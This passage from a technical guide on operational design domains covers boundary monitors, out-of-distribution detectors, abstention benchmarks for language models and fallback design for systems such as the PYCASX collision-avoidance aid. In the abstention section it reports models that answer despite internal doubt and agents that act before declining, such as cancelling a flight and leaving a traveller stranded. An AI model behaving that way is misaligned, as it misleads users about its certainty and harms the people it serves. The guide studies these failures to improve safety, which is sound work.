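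A system often cannot measure the condition that its domain specifies. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, the domain of an autonomous car sets a maximum intensity of rain. The car has automatic windscreen wipers with a rain sensor, and it treats the limit as reached when the wipers switch to their rapid setting. The wiper setting is a proxy, a measurement that stands in for the condition of interest. It is acceptable because the wipers switch below the domain's maximum intensity, so the car recognises the boundary early.

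That argument holds only while the sensor works as it did when the developers compared the two thresholds. A dirty sensor might respond too late, and spray from a lorry might trigger it on a dry day. A scenario that relies on a proxy should therefore include a case in which the proxy does not match the real condition.

PYCASX has no sensor for aircraft that do not broadcast. As a proxy, it could use a map of the airspace where every aircraft must carry ADS-B. Outside that airspace, the display could warn the crew that aircraft that do not broadcast may be present. The map can't show whether one is there, and it doesn't help if a transmitter fails where the rules require one.

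Developers can also place the boundary used in operation inside the real one. Hawkins and colleagues describe a drone that can fly in winds below 15 km/h with gusts of up to 20 km/h, but uses a simpler limit of 12 km/h. They do not derive the margin of 3 km/h, but a developer could calculate one like this:

margin = sensor error + rate of change × delay

In an invented example, the sensor error is 1 km/h, the wind strengthens by 0.5 km/h every second and the delay is 4 seconds, so the margin is 1 + 0.5 × 4 = 3 km/h. With this margin, the drone stays on the ground at 13 km/h, even though it could fly safely. The simpler limit also ignores gusts, so the developers must show that gusts above 20 km/h are sufficiently unlikely when the wind is below 12 km/h.

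A delay in recognition matters most when the system moves fast. Suppose a car's fog sensor takes a reading every half second, and the software averages four readings to suppress noise. Recognition then takes about 2 seconds. At 30 metres per second (108 km/h), the car travels 60 metres into the fog before it can begin to respond, and it then needs more distance to slow down. Two aircraft at PYCASX's maximum closing speed of 1,200 knots get two-thirds of a nautical mile closer in the same time.

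A system can gain some time by predicting that it is about to leave its design conditions. *Towards the Monitoring of Operational Design Domains Using Temporal Scene Analysis* (Girija, Christensen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a method for AI-based collision avoidance that assesses which situations the system may be about to encounter. The method takes a database of scenarios generated from the description of the operational design domain, cuts them into scenes and rearranges the scenes into new scenarios. It suits conditions that develop gradually, such as a descent towards 10,000 feet, better than sudden failures.

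### Comparing measurements with the domain table

A monitor can check measured conditions against the domain table or check whether the inputs resemble the training data. *Assurance Strategies for Safe AI Operation*, a DLR poster by Torens and Gupta, finds requirements for both checks in certification guidance.

To build a monitor for the domain table, a developer can go through it row by row:

1. Name the sensor or data source that shows whether the condition holds.
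2. Turn the permitted range into a limit with a margin.
3. Decide how long a violation must last before it counts.
4. Add rules for conditions that depend on one another.
5. Decide what the monitor reports when a measurement is missing. "Unknown" should not count as "inside".

Developers should define the domain before they choose the sensors. *Building Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which deals with railways, quotes this idea from the specification DIN DKE SPEC 99004, under which developers use the domain to work out what sensing they need to detect its limits. The domain can also set limits on the input itself. In the paper's example, experts limited the brightness of an image and allowed the photographed part to be rotated by up to 30 degrees either way and displaced by up to 5 millimetres.

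Rules like these are easy to inspect, and developers can verify them with established methods. But they cover only what someone can measure. For the five conditions on the PYCASX shortlist, recognition would have to come from different places:

| Condition | Possible measurement | Limit of the measurement |
|---|---|---|
| Intruder without ADS-B | None on board | The controller or the pilots have to notice it |
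| Adverse weather | Ice detector, estimated wind | Needs a numerical limit instead of "adverse" |
| Traffic density above the limit | Number of aircraft received within 20 nautical miles | Leaves out aircraft that do not broadcast |
| Pilot reacts after five seconds | Time from the advice to the manoeuvre | Available only after the delay has happened |
| Wrong GPS position | Comparison with inertial navigation | Small errors look like normal differences |

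The scenario text should therefore state who or what recognises the condition, and from which signal. For example, "the system detects that it has left its domain" would be false in the scenario where the intruder has no ADS-B.

### Detecting inputs unlike the training data

The other kind of monitor learns what normal data look like, so it does not need a list of conditions. It scores how unusual each new input is and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a threshold. Researchers call this out-of-distribution detection.

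One of the oldest scores is the Mahalanobis distance, which Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026), in *OOD-RL-Bench*, include in a comparison of eight detectors. The developer takes a set of normal data and calculates the mean μ of each measured quantity and the covariance matrix Σ, which records how much the quantities vary and how far they vary together. The score of a new input x is

z = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ)

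Developers may add a small constant to the diagonal of Σ to keep the calculation stable. The score grows as the input moves away from the mean, fastest in directions where the normal data hardly vary.

Suppose the two quantities are an aeroplane's pitch angle and its climb rate, each expressed in standard deviations from its mean. They usually rise together, with a correlation of 0.9. An aeroplane with its nose high and climbing fast, at (2, 2), scores 4.2, while one with its nose equally high but descending fast, at (2, −2), scores 80. A monitor with separate ranges for pitch and climb rate would accept both, because each value is unremarkable on its own, but the higher score shows that the second combination is unusual.

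The developer calculates the scores of normal data that was not used to fit the detector and sets the threshold at a high percentile of those scores. At the 99th percentile, about 1 percent of normal inputs cause a false alarm. If the two quantities follow a bell-shaped distribution, this threshold is about 9.2, so the detector accepts the climbing aeroplane and rejects the descending one. A higher threshold causes fewer false alarms but misses more unfamiliar inputs.

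A model's high confidence does not show that an input is familiar. Mittag and colleagues point to early research in which neural classifiers assigned high confidence to anomalous inputs. Using the model's own confidence as the score would still be simpler, since many models already produce one, and low confidence can be a useful warning.

Many newer detectors are themselves neural networks, so they need checking too. Christensen and colleagues left them out of their work on reconstructing domains from data because a learned detector would need its own training, assurance and design domain. That is a good reason to prefer simple detectors where they are adequate, though camera images are often too complex for them.

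*Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* calls for detecting both single unusual inputs and shifts in the data as a whole, for example after a change to a road layout. Each image may look ordinary while the mix of images slowly moves away from the training data. The developers may then have to retrain the model and the detector, and revise the safety case.

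### What monitors have achieved in experiments

*Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) tested both approaches on a neural network that finds the runway in landing images from LARD, a public dataset. Only 64 percent of the dataset's 12,212 training images met the team's position and attitude limits, so the team removed the rest before training.

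The team's domain monitor checked the aircraft's distance from the runway, its two path angles, and its roll, pitch and yaw. The domain also required clear daylight and good weather, but the monitor could not check these because the dataset had no usable weather or lighting measurements. A training-data monitor compared each image's brightness, saturation, entropy and amount of edges with their distribution in the training set. The team added a third monitor, for what they call the model's scope, which checked the network's internals for patterns that had not accompanied correct detections in training.

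The test used 2,212 synthetic images of 79 other runways. The network made an error on 20.2 percent of them. The percentages below follow from the team's results:

| Monitor | Share of the network's errors caught | Correctly processed images rejected, as a share of all images | Errors among accepted images |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 0% | 20.2% |
| Domain | 23% | 15.9% | 19.6% |
| Training data | 20% | 15.0% | 19.9% |
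| Model scope | 20% | 6.6% | 18.1% |
| All three | 48% | 31.1% | 17.7% |

Together, the monitors caught about half the errors, but they rejected 41 percent of all images to do so, and results on the accepted images were only slightly more reliable than without monitoring. The model-scope monitor alone achieved almost the same reliability while rejecting 11 percent. Dario and colleagues conclude that the loss of availability is still too high for safety-critical use.

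These figures slightly understate how well the domain monitor recognises the boundary. The team counted a rejection as wrong whenever the network had found the runway, even if the aircraft was outside the permitted approach. Such a rejection is correct when the test is boundary recognition. A developer should therefore report separately how often the monitor recognises the boundary and how often it prevents an error.

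In a second experiment, the team degraded the images with fog, blur, noise and excess brightness. In the thickest fog, the training-data monitor caught 96 percent of the network's errors, but it also rejected nearly all the images that the network got right. With medium frosted-glass blur, the network failed on 39 percent of the images, and the same monitor caught only 16 percent of these errors. With strong noise, the network failed on 82 percent of the images, and the model-scope monitor caught only 6 percent of these errors. The model-scope monitor checks the network's detections, so it may have had nothing to check when the network did not detect the runway.

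Still images cannot show how long detection takes. Mittag and colleagues measured this with a simulated lunar lander that a trained network steers. They fitted each detector to 30 normal flights and then introduced nine kinds of disturbance, such as noisy measurements, a stuck engine control or a gradual change in how the craft responds. Each disturbance began at step 166 of 500, and the team ran 20 flights with each. Four of the eight detectors show the range of results:

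| Detector | Ranking quality | False alarms when catching 95% | Average delay in steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction of the craft's next state | 0.874 | 38% | 272 |
| Statistics over a moving time window | 0.839 | 38% | 49 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 0.649 | 74% | 109 |
| Cumulative sum of deviations | 0.495 | 81% | 146 |

Ranking quality is the chance that a disturbed moment gets a higher score than a normal moment at the same point in the flight, so 0.5 is no better than guessing. The detector with the best ranking quality was the slowest of the eight to raise an alarm. Its threshold was the highest score seen in a set of normal flights, which made false alarms rare but kept the scores for most disturbances below the threshold for a long time. When the team changed how the craft responded to its main engine, this detector raised no alarm during the flight. A developer who chose it for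 its ranking quality alone would often get alarms too late.

Mild disturbances were also harder to detect than strong ones. For a general change in the craft's response, the best-ranked detector's false-alarm rate at 95 percent detection fell from 70 percent at the lowest severity to 17 percent at the highest. Tests that use only extreme conditions will therefore overstate a monitor's performance near the boundary of the design conditions, where recognition should begin.

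Results from a toy spacecraft and synthetic runways show that a developer needs at least three figures for each condition: the detection rate, the false-alarm rate at the same threshold, and the delay. These results give little indication of the detection rate that PYCASX would achieve.

### Why most alarms can be false

Even a much better monitor can produce mostly false alarms if the system rarely leaves its domain. Suppose 10 of 10,000 one-minute intervals lie outside the domain, and a monitor catches 95 percent of them with a false-alarm rate of 1 percent:

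- Real alarms: 0.95 × 10 = 9.5
- False alarms: 0.01 × 9,990 = 99.9
- Share of alarms that are real: 9.5 ÷ 109.4 ≈ 9 percent

The crew would get a false alarm about every 100 minutes, and roughly ten of every eleven alarms would be false. They might soon stop taking the alarms seriously, and an ignored alarm would not start a fallback. About half the alarms would be real at a false-alarm rate of 0.1 percent, but only about one in 400 would be real at 38 percent, the rate for the two best detectors in the lander experiment.

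The developer could require two detections in a row before the alarm sounds. If errors in successive intervals were independent, this would cut false alarms to about one in 10,000 intervals, and 90 percent of alarms would be real. But detection would fall from 95 to about 90 percent, and each alarm would come an interval later. Errors are also rarely independent, because the cause of an error, such as low sun on a camera, often persists into the next interval.

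A false-alarm rate that is tolerable in one application can be unacceptable in another. A drone that lands on a false alarm loses a few minutes, but a car that stops on a motorway for one may cause a collision, so false alarms belong in the hazard analysis too. A scenario writer can cover them by adding a flight in which the alarm sounds although nothing is wrong.

### Language models that should decline to answer

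For a language model, the counterpart of boundary recognition is abstention. The model outputs a statement that it cannot answer, a note on what is missing or a question, rather than a definite answer. The same system usually has to perform the task and recognise the boundary.

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on 20 datasets with more than 35,000 unanswerable questions. Some questions rest on a false premise, some have no known answer and others lack necessary details. For example, nobody can calculate a dog's drug dose at 5 milligrams per kilogram without knowing the dog's weight. Larger models abstained hardly any better than smaller ones. Extra training in step-by-step reasoning reduced abstention by 24 percent on average, even in mathematics and science. Models often gave a definite answer after expressing doubt in their reasoning.

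Those models, among them GPT-4o and o1, are now old, and the language model that graded the answers agreed with human annotators only 88 percent of the time. The gap between doubt and behaviour has appeared elsewhere, though. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (2025) reports that reasoning models internally represent whether a problem is solvable but fail to abstain when it is not. In such cases, the information needed for recognition is in the model but does not reach the user.

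Late recognition that a system has left its design conditions is more serious when the model can act as well as answer. *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 models on 263 pairs of tasks in simulated software environments. The tasks in each pair differ in one detail, which determines whether the model can safely carry out the task or should decline or query it. A model scores only if it handles both tasks correctly, so one that always acts or always refuses gets zero, and random choice gets at most 25 percent. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, scored 59.5 percent, and 13 of the 17 scored below 50 percent. Newer models have appeared since, so these percentages may be out of date.

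Some models abstained only after they had acted. When asked to cancel a flight and book a window seat on the next one, they cancelled the flight, found no suitable seat and then reported the problem, which left the traveller with no flight. This is the timing fault from the twelve checks. Similar pairs would also be good for testing other monitors, because they measure both missed boundaries and false alarms.

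Training can change this behaviour. Arora, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully*, explain that a model rewarded only for success has nothing to lose by guessing. They set the reward at 1 for a correct answer, 0 for an error and c, a value in between, for abstaining. If a model's chance of being right is p, answering pays on average p and abstaining pays c, so it should answer only when p is greater than c. Ordinary training with this reward could collapse into a model that always abstained, because the learning signal faded once one outcome dominated. The team therefore trained the model to maximise

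(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The first term becomes very negative if success becomes rare, which keeps the model from always abstaining. On problems from AIME, a mathematics competition, the most cautious setting (c = 0.8) reduced errors from 79.1 to 8.9 percent and lowered the success rate by 3.1 percentage points. The success rate was therefore at most 17.8 percent, so at least a third of the answers the model still gave were wrong.

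AIME problems all have answers, so the experiment shows that a model can learn to recognise problems too hard for it. Recognising a question that nobody should answer is a different task. *Two Axes of LLM Abstention* (2026) argues that the two tasks need different signals, and that a single threshold on the model's uncertainty cannot capture both.

The hospital that uses a language model for discharge letters needs a further check. If a doctor asks the model to recommend a drug dose, the model may be confident and even correct. The request is outside the domain only because the hospital has not approved this use, so measuring the model's uncertainty cannot detect it. The hospital therefore has to check requests against its own rules, for example by putting a filter in front of the model. It could test the filter on pairs of requests, one to copy a dose from the notes and one to suggest a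 new dose. The filter should block only the second, because ordinary letters include doses copied from the notes.

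## Checking what the fallback does and whether it can cope

If the hospital's filter blocks a request for a drug dose, the patient still needs the drug. Recognising a boundary only starts the fallback, which then has to work in the conditions that triggered it. Every fallback also has its own design conditions. For example, a driver has to be awake, a remote assistant needs a data link, and a pilot looking for traffic needs clear air. A scenario that ends with "the crew take over" does not check whether the fallback would work.

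### Kinds of fallback and what they need

| Fallback | What it needs | What can disable it |
|---|---|---|
| Handover to a person present | Someone who can act, with the information and time to understand the situation | The person is asleep, busy or out of practice |
| Remote assistance | A data link, a usable view of the scene and a free assistant | A network failure, or too many requests at once |
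| Simpler conventional function | Valid inputs and a rule for when to switch to it | A faulty sensor that feeds both functions |
| Reduced mode | Knowledge of what the system can still do | Damage worse than the system has calculated |
| Manoeuvre to a minimal risk condition | Working controls and a safe place to end up | Failed brakes, or a road without a hard shoulder |
| Return to the domain | A condition that the system can escape | Bad weather along the whole route |
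| Continuing, because stopping is worse | Grounds for believing that, and a limit on how long | Conditions that keep getting worse |

A writer can test a fallback by asking whether the out-of-design condition could also cause something in the right-hand column. For example, fog that obscures a car's camera view also obscures it for the remote assistant watching through that camera.

For road vehicles, the choice of fallback depends partly on the level of automation. Fraunhofer IKS's *What happens when AI fails to deliver?* explains that a car at level 3 on the SAE scale of driving automation can hand over to its driver when it leaves the conditions it was designed for. A level 4 car cannot count on a driver, so it slows down, looks for a safe place and parks.

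Continuing is sometimes the least bad option, as with the infusion pump that keeps delivering the last approved dose because stopping could harm the patient. The scenario then has to include how long that dose remains acceptable and what happens if nobody comes.

*Adaptive Operational Design Domain* (Mut, Sauter and colleagues, 2024), a set of DLR slides, describes a reduced mode for a car with damaged brakes. The intact car can apply up to 3 kilonewtons of braking force, and its domain covers forces of up to 2. If damage lowers the car's limit to 2.3 kilonewtons, the domain can stay the same. If the limit falls to 1.5, the domain shrinks to forces of up to 0.98 kilonewtons, which keeps roughly the same proportional margin as in the intact car, and the car has to drive more slowly.

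The new speed limit follows from the formula for the braking distance s at speed v and deceleration a:

s = v² / (2a)

Deceleration is proportional to braking force, so for the same stopping distance the permitted speed is proportional to the square root of the force. A cut from 2 to 0.98 kilonewtons leaves 49 percent of the force and 70 percent of the speed, which lowers a limit of 100 km/h to 70. The slides describe the loss of speed as proportional to the loss of force, which would give 49 km/h and is stricter than necessary. In their simulated demonstration, with top speeds of 5 and 2 metres per second, neither run ended in a collision, but in one the car did not reach its goal. A reduced mode can prevent harm and still leave a vehicle stranded, so the scenario has to cover what happens next.

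### What PYCASX's Safety Net corrects

PYCASX has a fallback that needs no people. Lookup tables correct its neural networks, and the developers call the combination a Safety Net. In *Towards Certifiable AI in Aviation*, Christensen, Zaeske and colleagues (2024) describe the tables as sparse because they hold only the points where the networks are known to fail. The errors they correct can be serious. In *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, Bak and Tran (2022) reached the conclusion stated in the title by analysing the closed loop, in which each piece of advice changes the aircraft's path and therefore the next input.

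Developers build a Safety Net in four steps:

1. They divide the range of each input into steps, which gives a grid of possible situations.
2. They train the networks on every point of the grid. They keep no separate test data, because the networks have to reproduce a finite table, not generalise from examples.
3. They run the trained networks at every point and compare the advice with the original table.
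4. They store each point where the two disagree, together with the correct advice.

In flight, the software rounds the current situation to the nearest grid point and looks it up in the stored list. If the point is there, the software returns the stored advice. If not, it uses the network.

Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, built a safety net for each half of the system. The 40 networks of HCAS, which gives the horizontal advice, were right at 99.65 percent of about 2.2 million grid points. The nine networks of VCAS, which gives the vertical advice, were right at 97.77 percent of about 36 million. The safety-net tables therefore hold roughly 7,500 corrections for HCAS and 814,000 for VCAS. The two systems together take up about 228 mebibytes, compared with at least 4 gibibytes for the original tables. A current flight management computer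 has 512 megabytes of memory. On a workstation, an answer takes less than a ten-thousandth of a second on average, while ACAS X updates its advice about once a second.

The combined system gives the original advice at every grid point, however poor the networks are, because a worse network only means a longer table. But the Safety Net detects nothing in flight. It recalls errors that the developers found beforehand, so it is of little use in the five out-of-design conditions on the PYCASX shortlist:

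- If an intruder has no ADS-B, there is no input and nothing to look up.
- If the GPS position is wrong, the Safety Net returns the right advice for the wrong place.
- If the pilot reacts after five seconds, the advice still comes no earlier than the original table provides.
- If traffic is too dense, it can correct the advice about each intruder, but another part of PYCASX has to resolve the conflicts between them.
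- If ice prevents the aircraft from climbing, correct advice to climb does not help.

The guarantee also holds only at the grid points. When the aircraft are within 100 feet of each other in altitude, the VCAS grid has a point every 25 feet, so rounding to the nearest point changes little. Beyond 4,000 feet the points are 1,000 feet apart, and the software treats an intruder 4,600 feet above as 5,000 feet above. In HCAS, the grid values for time to closest approach go from 40 to 60 seconds with nothing between, so 49 seconds counts as 40. The original tables interpolate between their points, and an earlier Safety Net by another team came with a proof for continuous regions. Christensen and colleagues leave such a proof for their own version to future work.

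The grid is itself a set of design conditions, and it differs from the conditions that Werner and colleagues wrote down for PYCASX and its two learned parts:

| Quantity | Safety Net grid | PYCASX domain tables |
|---|---|---|
| Speed of each aircraft | 200 ft/s (about 118 kn) only | 0 to 600 kn |
| Distance to the intruder | Up to 56,000 ft | Up to 122,000 ft |
| Difference in altitude | Up to 8,000 ft | Up to 10,000 ft |
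| Time to closest approach (VCAS) | Up to 40 s | Up to 60 s |
| Vertical rate | Up to 6,000 ft/min | Up to 5,000 ft/min |

The row for speed matters most. In the written encounter, the airliner flies at 300 knots and the light aircraft at 180. Even if the light aircraft did broadcast its position, the horizontal advice would come from a table made for two aircraft each flying at 118 knots. Christensen and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed speeds cover none of the range in the full ACAS Xu standard. They present their work as a demonstration of the method. A version for the full standard would need far larger tables.

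Proofs about the networks have similar limits. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* proves its networks safe only within certain bounds on how the aircraft move.

### Crossing the boundary

A fallback can be sound in itself and still fail at the moment of switching. Activity 24 of the York guidance deals with this moment. Hawkins and colleagues combine two questions, whether the system is inside its domain and whether it is operating autonomously, which gives four states:

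- State 1: autonomous, inside the domain
- State 2: autonomous, outside the domain
- State 3: not autonomous, inside the domain
- State 4: not autonomous, outside the domain

Twelve transitions are possible between them. The guidance rates them as follows:

| From | To state 1 | To state 2 | To state 3 | To state 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| State 1 | – | Higher risk, perhaps temporary | Safe if the handover succeeds in time | Safe if the handover succeeds in time |
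| State 2 | Lower risk, should be safe | – | Should be safe | Should be safe |
| State 3 | Normal | Should never happen | – | Should be safe |
| State 4 | Normal | Should never happen | Should be safe | – |

Developers adapt this model to their own system, record what triggers each transition, and look for ways it could be unsafe. PYCASX never flies the aircraft, so "autonomous" here must mean that the crew rely on its picture of the traffic. In the written encounter, the crew move from state 1 to state 2 without noticing when the light aircraft approaches. The controller's warning moves them to state 4, and they return to state 1 once the light aircraft is behind them.

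The guidance's condition about time should apply to every transition that gives a task to a person. The guidance attaches it to the handovers that start in state 1, but not to the move from state 2 to state 4, which it expects to be safe because it ends a high-risk operation. But a crew who hear about the light aircraft 15 seconds before it reaches them are in state 4 and still in great danger.

The guidance also attributes the transitions that "should never happen" to errors in detection or processing, but a person can cause one too. If a crew switch on PYCASX at 8,000 feet, they move from state 4 to state 2 even though all the equipment is working. The developers could prevent this with a lock that keeps the aid off below 10,000 feet.

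Repeated switching multiplies these risks. In the guidance's example of a channel of varying width, the autonomous ship can make two opposite mistakes: keeping control where the channel is too narrow for it, or giving up control where the channel is wide and the crew are not ready. Suppose a voyage includes six narrow stretches, so that control passes to the crew and back six times. If each of the 12 transfers has a 1 percent chance of going wrong, the chance of at least one failure is

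1 − 0.99¹² ≈ 11 percent

If the crew keep control from the first narrow stretch to the last, only two transfers remain and the chance falls to about 2 percent, but the crew have more work. Hawkins and colleagues suggest another remedy, a route with wider channels.

### Choosing a minimum risk strategy

In Activity 25, developers decide how the system should respond outside its domain to keep the risk as low as possible. They base this minimum risk strategy on the hazardous scenarios they have found outside the domain and on the unsafe transitions. They must then justify the strategy in writing and, in Activity 26, show that the system carries it out.

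Often the safest strategy is to return to the design conditions. A submersible that has sunk below its permitted depth can do this by rising, but a car in extreme weather cannot change the weather, so its developers need another way to reduce the risk.

Some systems need a set of fallback behaviours rather than one action. Hawkins and colleagues give the example of a satellite that loses contact with the ground during an eclipse and then suffers an onboard failure. It enters a "safe mode", in which it turns its solar panels to the sun, points its antenna at the ground and listens for commands. An underwater robot could have a similar mode, but its designers must also protect nearby ships and people. A road vehicle has to protect its occupants and everyone around it, possibly while coping with an onboard failure.

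For PYCASX, the strategy would also be a set of behaviours. The crew would listen to the controller, keep looking outside, draw no conclusion from a blank display, and ask early for a different altitude.

### Following a scenario to its end

Many scenario texts stop when the fallback begins. To find out whether it is sufficient, the writer has to follow events further:

1. Name the fallback that starts.
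2. Check whether the conditions it needs hold in this scenario.
3. Check whether it can finish in time.
4. Describe the state it leads to, and decide whether that state is stable.
5. If the fallback fails or the state is not stable, go back to step 1 with the next fallback.

The trace ends when it reaches a stable state or when no fallback is left. A state is stable if everyone stays safe for a stated period without anyone having to act. A car parked in a lay-by usually meets this definition, but a car stopped in a motorway lane does not, because the traffic behind it has to react.

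The combined PYCASX scenario, in which an intruder without ADS-B approaches in thick cloud, shows how a trace can branch. The first fallback is the controller's warning. It works only if the radar shows the light aircraft, the controller notices the conflict, and the radio frequency is free. If so, the airliner descends, and this branch ends with the two aircraft passing at a safe distance.

If the radar is out of service, that fallback fails. The next one is the crew's lookout, but the cloud blocks their view. The pilot of the light aircraft is in the same cloud. Nobody has another option, so this branch ends in a possible collision.

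This has to be explicit in the scenario, because writing only that "the crew rely on the controller" would hide a choice the developers and the airline have to make. They can close the branch, for example with a rule that keeps crews out of cloud wherever the controller has no radar. If they leave it open, they should record who accepts the risk.

### The time budget

A fallback that works in principle may still come too late. The times for its parts have to satisfy

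t(recognition) + t(alert) + t(human response) + t(manoeuvre) < t(harm)

where t(harm) is the time from the start of the condition until someone could be hurt.

The human response is usually the hardest part to estimate. Hawkins and colleagues report experiments in which drivers took around 35 seconds to stabilise their steering after taking over from an automated car. They stress that the response lasts until the person understands the situation and can operate the system safely. Putting a hand on the wheel after two seconds therefore does not complete the response.

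Suppose a car travels at 30 metres per second (108 km/h) and needs 2 seconds to recognise a boundary, 1 second to alert the driver, 35 seconds for the driver's response and 10 seconds for the manoeuvre. The total is 48 seconds, of which only the 35 seconds for the driver's response comes from experiments. If the motorway ends in 2 kilometres, the car has 67 seconds, which is enough for the handover. If unexpected roadworks begin 300 metres ahead, it has 10 seconds, which is far too little.

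The car can still stop before the roadworks. It travels 60 metres during recognition and, if it then brakes at 3 metres per second squared, another 150 metres before stopping. The total is 210 metres, which leaves 90 to spare. Comparing distances is better than comparing times here, because braking also delays the car's arrival at the roadworks. UN Regulation No. 157 requires both fallbacks.

The automation must also keep driving while the driver gets ready. With the figures above, it must keep control for 36 seconds after it has recognised the boundary, while the car travels more than a kilometre. A handover to an unprepared driver is therefore possible only if the system remains fairly safe just outside its domain.

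For the PYCASX encounter, timing starts at the controller's first call, when the aircraft are eight miles and 60 seconds apart. The descent takes about 22 seconds to reach the target of 500 feet. The remote pilots' response times, 4 and 12 seconds, are modelling assumptions from *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*.

| Part | Pilot on board, no delay | Remote pilot, quick | Remote pilot, slow |
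|---|---|---|---|
| Hearing the warning and looking for the aircraft | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Asking for a new altitude and getting it | 15 s | 15 s | 15 s |
| Delay before the descent begins | 0 s | 4 s | 12 s |
| Descending 500 feet | 22 s | 22 s | 22 s |
| Total | 52 s | 56 s | 64 s |
| Time to harm | 60 s | 60 s | 60 s |

The slow remote pilot's aircraft would pass only about 410 feet below the light aircraft. The time can be saved elsewhere. If the controller orders the descent in her first call, she eliminates the 15 seconds of searching, and even the slow pilot has time left.

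The figures in a time budget should come from slow responses, not typical ones. If the developers use the median response time and leave no margin, half of all users will respond too late. It is safer to use a time that, say, 95 percent of users can meet, and to write a separate scenario for the rest.

### When many systems need help at once

A fallback may work for one vehicle and fail for a fleet. Suppose 40 vehicles stop in a sudden snowstorm and ask a centre with five remote assistants for help at the same moment. Each request takes 30 seconds. The assistants deal with five vehicles at a time, so they need eight rounds:

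40 ÷ 5 × 30 s = 240 s

The first five vehicles get their answer after 30 seconds and the last five after four minutes. The average wait is 135 seconds. If a vehicle can safely wait for only one minute, the centre helps ten of the 40 in time. It would need 20 assistants to help all 40 in time.

Ordinary workload figures do not show this problem. If each of the 40 vehicles asks for help once an hour, at scattered times, the requests take 20 minutes of work in total, and the five assistants are busy for less than 7 percent of their time. A manager who saw that figure might cut the staff. But out-of-design conditions often affect many vehicles at once, because the cause is a storm, a network failure or a software update that all of them received.

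Air traffic control can also be too slow a fallback when several aircraft need it at once. If GPS jamming disturbs PYCASX on six aircraft in one area, their crews may all call the same controller. They share one radio frequency, so only one can speak at a time. At 15 seconds per exchange, the sixth crew gets an answer after 90 seconds, which is too late if they have only one minute to act.

Designers can add staff, give urgent requests priority or shorten each exchange. A more robust solution is to ensure that every vehicle reaches a stable state before requesting help, so that a long queue causes delays but does not endanger anyone. The scenario should state how many systems the condition affects at once, because a description of a single vehicle cannot show a queue.

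### Can a person serve as fallback after long inactivity?

The time budget assumes that the person responds at all. It is disputed whether designers can rely on this when the person has had nothing to do for hours.

Hawkins and colleagues accept handover to a human as an appropriate strategy in many situations, but most of what they report is reason for caution. Watching a machine is dull, and people are generally poor at it. Even when they are monitoring, they often miss the moment to intervene, and the task is harder if they are far from the system. They also get little practice when handovers are rare. A driver who covers 10,000 kilometres a year in a car that does 99 percent of the driving gets only 100 kilometres of practice. The handovers that do occur tend to come in difficult situations that demand more skill than usual.

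People can also take over when they should not. An operator who does not understand why the system is behaving as it is may override a safe action and make the situation worse. If it is unclear who has authority, the person and the system may each act as if the other is in control, or as if neither is.

Regulators and engineers still build systems around human fallback, partly because a person can deal with events for which nobody wrote a rule. Fraunhofer IKS, for example, describes a level 3 driver who takes control and handles the situation safely at their own discretion. Adelard's *Characterisation of safety of AI technologies and AI framework* (2026), a report for the UK's nuclear regulator, says that operators may have to act as "intelligent supervisors" who diagnose faults in the AI as they emerge. It lists this among the new challenges AI brings and recommends human-factors methods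 that help operators develop an appropriate level of trust.

Aviation is the best practical argument for human fallback. Airline pilots must keep their skills current and hold formal certificates, and ICAO expects them to respond to a first collision advisory within five seconds. Hawkins and colleagues also mention pilots' certification, but consider it unrealistic to expect the same of people in many other settings.

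The case for caution includes measurements of drivers, while the case for human fallback rests mainly on rules, training and people's flexibility. A rule that pilots should respond within five seconds does not show how fast they actually respond. The importance of the 35 seconds for steering also depends on the task. That delay is far too long for a car approaching roadworks but hardly matters to an operator who has half an hour to shut down a process.

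Where harm could follow within a minute, the stronger argument is against relying only on an inactive person for protection. The system should reach a stable state by itself before a person decides what to do next. Where there is more time, a person who practises regularly and has other work to do on the same task can be a good fallback.

PYCASX's crew are in between. They fly the aircraft and talk to the controller throughout the flight, so a radio warning reaches people who are already at work. But keeping a lookout means searching for hours for an aircraft that almost never appears, beside a display that has usually been right. A scenario that relies on the lookout should therefore begin with a crew three hours into a quiet flight.

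## Running the scenarios and deciding what the results mean

Testing a crew three hours into a quiet flight is expensive, and a team with a flight simulator might manage 20 such runs in a month. The team could run 100,000 encounters overnight by replacing the pilots with software, but the simulated pilots would be only as inattentive as the programmers made them. The team therefore has to decide what it wants to know before choosing a method.

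### Which method suits which question

| Method | Question it suits | Use for PYCASX | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tabletop walk-through | Does everyone know what to do, and is anything missing? | Pilots and a controller talk through the encounter | People describe what they would do, which may differ from what they do |
| Computer simulation | How often does the fallback fail across many variations? | Vary speeds, angles and pilot delays | The results depend on the models |
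| Simulator with real crews | How fast and how well do people respond? | Three quiet hours, then a light aircraft | Few runs, and the crew know it is a test |
| Fault injection | What happens when an input is wrong or missing? | Freeze the GPS position, or delete one aircraft's broadcasts | Covers only faults that somebody thought of |
| Formal verification | Can a bad outcome occur anywhere in a model? | Check every pilot delay up to a limit | The model may leave out what matters |
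| Closed track or test range | Do the real equipment and the fallback work together? | Two aircraft fly the encounter with a safe height difference | Costly, and the worst conditions are too dangerous |
| Supervised operation | Which conditions occur in practice, and how often? | Run PYCASX silently on real flights and compare it with radar | Nobody can order a rare condition |

The cheap methods should usually come first. If a tabletop walk-through shows that nobody knows who orders the descent, the team can fix that before paying for a flight test.

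Fault injection means feeding a deliberate error into a system that otherwise runs normally. To choose the errors, Werner and colleagues suggest that developers use the sensors' characteristics and the safety assessment of the whole system to find regions where input data may be invalid, then test the learned model there. The results can also guide the design of the monitor.

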